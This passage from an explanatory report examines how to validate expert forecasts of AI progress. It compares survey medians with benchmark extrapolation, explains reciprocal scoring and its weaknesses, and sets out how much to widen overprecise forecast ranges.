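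Past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy in general forecasting, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project. Reliably distinguishing skill from luck takes about 100 different questions, which took nine months in that project. It would probably take longer with AI questions whose answers tend to be correlated.

There is very little evidence on whether accuracy on near-term AI questions predicts accuracy on later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their views on long-run risks, including how worried they were about AI. Nobody yet knows which long-run views are right, so short-run accuracy may still predict long-run accuracy. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a direct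 test over five to eight years.

Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on a precise question about next year's test score but poorly calibrated on when general AI will arrive. They also find no empirical basis for deciding how to weight AI researchers' forecasts against superforecasters'. In an older analysis they cite, which compared 95 predictions of AI timelines, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

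Optimism can also look like skill when forecasters are scored on a short record. If progress is unusually fast in the year used for scoring, the people with the highest forecasts will do best and get the most weight. The weighted panel will then do badly if progress slows. Scoring people on several years, or on areas of AI that advanced at different speeds, would reduce this problem.

Survey teams could write better seed questions for AI. To test knowledge of current models, a team could work with an organisation that tests new models and ask experts for percentiles of scores that the organisation has measured but not yet published. To test how well experts judge change, the team could give them the best score on a little-known older benchmark and ask what the best score was three years later. Fields such as speech recognition and translation could supply examples of fast and slow progress.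 Experts would recognise some benchmarks, so the test would be somewhat too easy.

The OECD has collected experts' judgments of what AI can already do. Researchers could check similar judgments within days by giving the same tasks to current systems. Doing well on this check would be limited evidence that an expert's forecast for 2035 is reliable, but the check would show which experts are overconfident about the present.

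*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also reports that few people have a good knowledge of both AI development and a risk area such as biology. Participants in the workshop behind the paper saw promise in using language models to simulate experts, partly because some simulated estimates correlate closely with human ones. Simulation would make panels cheaper but wouldn't validate them, because a simulation that closely matched an overprecise panel would be overprecise too.

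### Comparing experts with extrapolation

Comparing experts with a forecasting model helps only if the model has itself passed a test. Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of extrapolating AI progress. The method they chose starts by fitting a straight line to the best AI models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. It then fits an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a score on a particular benchmark.

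They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, dividing the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The chosen version had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models, compared with 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from release dates. Another version, which replaced the ratings with a summary of scores on other benchmarks, did slightly better at 8.2 points, but fewer models have all the scores it needs.

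In February 2025, they published forecasts for January 2026 on three of the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, which had closed a few weeks earlier. The table compares the two sets of forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Extrapolation | Survey median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

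Extrapolation was slightly closer on the first two benchmarks and much further off on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench forecast is not quite comparable, because it is for a simple set-up, while the other two are for the best publicly known software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones, so the software matters a lot. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

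Both methods were too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two. With a correlation of 0.5, three benchmarks from one year provide only as much information as 1.5 independent ones, so this comparison can't show which method is better. Extrapolation did better than individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but most of the tournament's questions weren't about AI. On MATH, extrapolating from the very low early scores would have badly missed the sudden jump to 50.3%.

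These tests also checked only the central forecasts. To estimate uncertainty about when models would reach a given score, Pimpale and colleagues refitted the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. The resulting ranges show how much the curves depend on which models are in the sample, but they assume that progress will keep following the same kind of curve. Nobody seems to have tested whether such ranges contain the right share of AI outcomes. Until someone does, an expert range narrower than the resampling range could mean that the expert is overprecise or that the resampling range is too wide.

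Choosing the shape of the curve is especially difficult. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proposes an alternative to exponential growth, but early data may not show which is right. When a quantity on an S-shaped curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it has roughly followed. After the exponential curve doubles five more times, it is 4.6 times as high as the S-shaped curve.

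Survey teams should therefore publish a simple extrapolation at the same time as the experts' answers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed past long-range forecasts, found that most had no baseline, which makes it hard to tell whether the questions were easy. Someone who builds a baseline afterwards can choose, even unintentionally, a curve that fits the results.

### Scoring forecasts that can't resolve

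Some questions won't resolve in time to be useful, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score the answers anyway. Organisers divide forecasters with strong track records into two groups that work separately. Each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer they get.

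The method can fail if people settle on an easy answer. In the researchers' example, three forecasters can answer the pandemic question with zero, with 100 million after a quick search, or with 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so any of these numbers wins if everyone chooses it. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious work, their best choice is to do it too.

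This also assumes that serious work will lead everyone to the same answer. That may be reasonable for next month's oil price, but experts who have studied AI for years still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Someone who can't guess what the other group will conclude may do best by choosing a well-known published date.

The researchers tested the method on 1,284 members of the public in June 2021. Participants gave 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for ten quantities, including temperatures, stock prices and Covid cases, at the end of that month. One group expected to be scored against the outcomes, another against superforecasters' answers, and a third not at all. The two scored groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. Across all five percentiles, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly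 worse than the group scored against outcomes.

The second comparison doesn't show whether either group's ranges had the right width. The researchers measured the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome. Unlike the pinball score, this rewards people for putting all five percentiles close together. In the researchers' example, someone gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as the percentiles of a temperature that turns out to be 75, and the squared distances add up to 1,125. Someone who answered 80 degrees for every percentile would have claimed to be certain and been wrong, but would have received a much better score of 125.

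Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information, because the other group won't have it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that none of them finds it is 0.5%. But large teams don't help with confidential results inside an AI company, which outsiders can't find by searching. An employee who knew that an unreleased model had made a breakthrough would score better by leaving it out of the forecast.

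The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The nine domain experts who answered had a median of 2046 and an interval from 2029 to 2100. Members of each group could predict their colleagues' views perfectly and still be wrong about AI. If the whole panel's ranges are too narrow, people who reproduce those ranges will get the best reciprocal scores.

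The method is therefore better at encouraging effort than at validating a variance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the gains in information may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. They argue that even these gains would be worthwhile, because so many lives could depend on better decisions.

### Whether to widen experts' ranges

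If none of these methods can validate an AI forecast, planners could assume that AI experts are as overprecise as other people and widen the experts' ranges. Overprecision has appeared among students, finance chiefs and most of the experts in Cooke's review, so using AI experts' ranges without widening them would need some justification.

The size of the correction can be calculated from coverage. An 80% range of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, while a range that holds only 36% of outcomes extends 0.47. Forecasters' 80% ranges that held only 36% of outcomes would therefore need to be 2.7 times as wide (1.28 / 0.47). The table applies the same calculation to three of the groups described earlier, assuming their forecasts were centred correctly.

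| Forecasters | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Widening needed | Effect on implied variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance chiefs, one-year stock returns | 80% | 36% | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
| Growth economists, seed questions | 90% | about 75% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Respondents to the 2025 AI survey | 80% | 81% | None | None |

No single correction factor would suit all three groups. A planner who applied the finance chiefs' correction to the AI survey would multiply a variance that was already about right by more than seven.

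Widening a group's ranges when they are already right can raise its expected penalty more than failing to widen ranges that are too narrow. Making correct ranges 2.7 times as wide nearly doubles the expected pinball penalty for the outer percentiles. If a group needs that correction and doesn't get it, its expected penalty is only about 44% higher than it would be with the correction. Planners may still prefer ranges that are too wide if an unexpected outcome would harm them much more than unnecessary preparation would.

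A fixed factor also doesn't account for the forecast horizon. If AI forecasters become more overconfident at longer horizons, as economic forecasters did in the analysis Axios described, a factor based on next year's scores would be too small for forecasts of 2035.

Applying the factor directly can also give impossible answers. If an expert's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for a benchmark are 60%, 80% and 90%, widening that range 2.7 times around the median would put the 90th percentile at 107%. The planner should first convert the scores to an unbounded scale, such as the logarithm of the odds (the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones). Widening the range on that scale and converting back gives about 22% to 97%. Ordinary logarithms work for costs and task lengths.

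Probability pooling is a more flexible correction because it widens the combined range most where experts disagree, but it won't help much if all the experts are confident in the same wrong answer.

A correction based on the same panel's record would be easier to defend than one borrowed from finance or economics. It would require results from several different years and a separate correction factor for each forecast horizon. For AI, the only coverage figure based on hundreds of individual ranges is the 81% from the 2025 survey, which comes from a single year and forecasts made about a year ahead.
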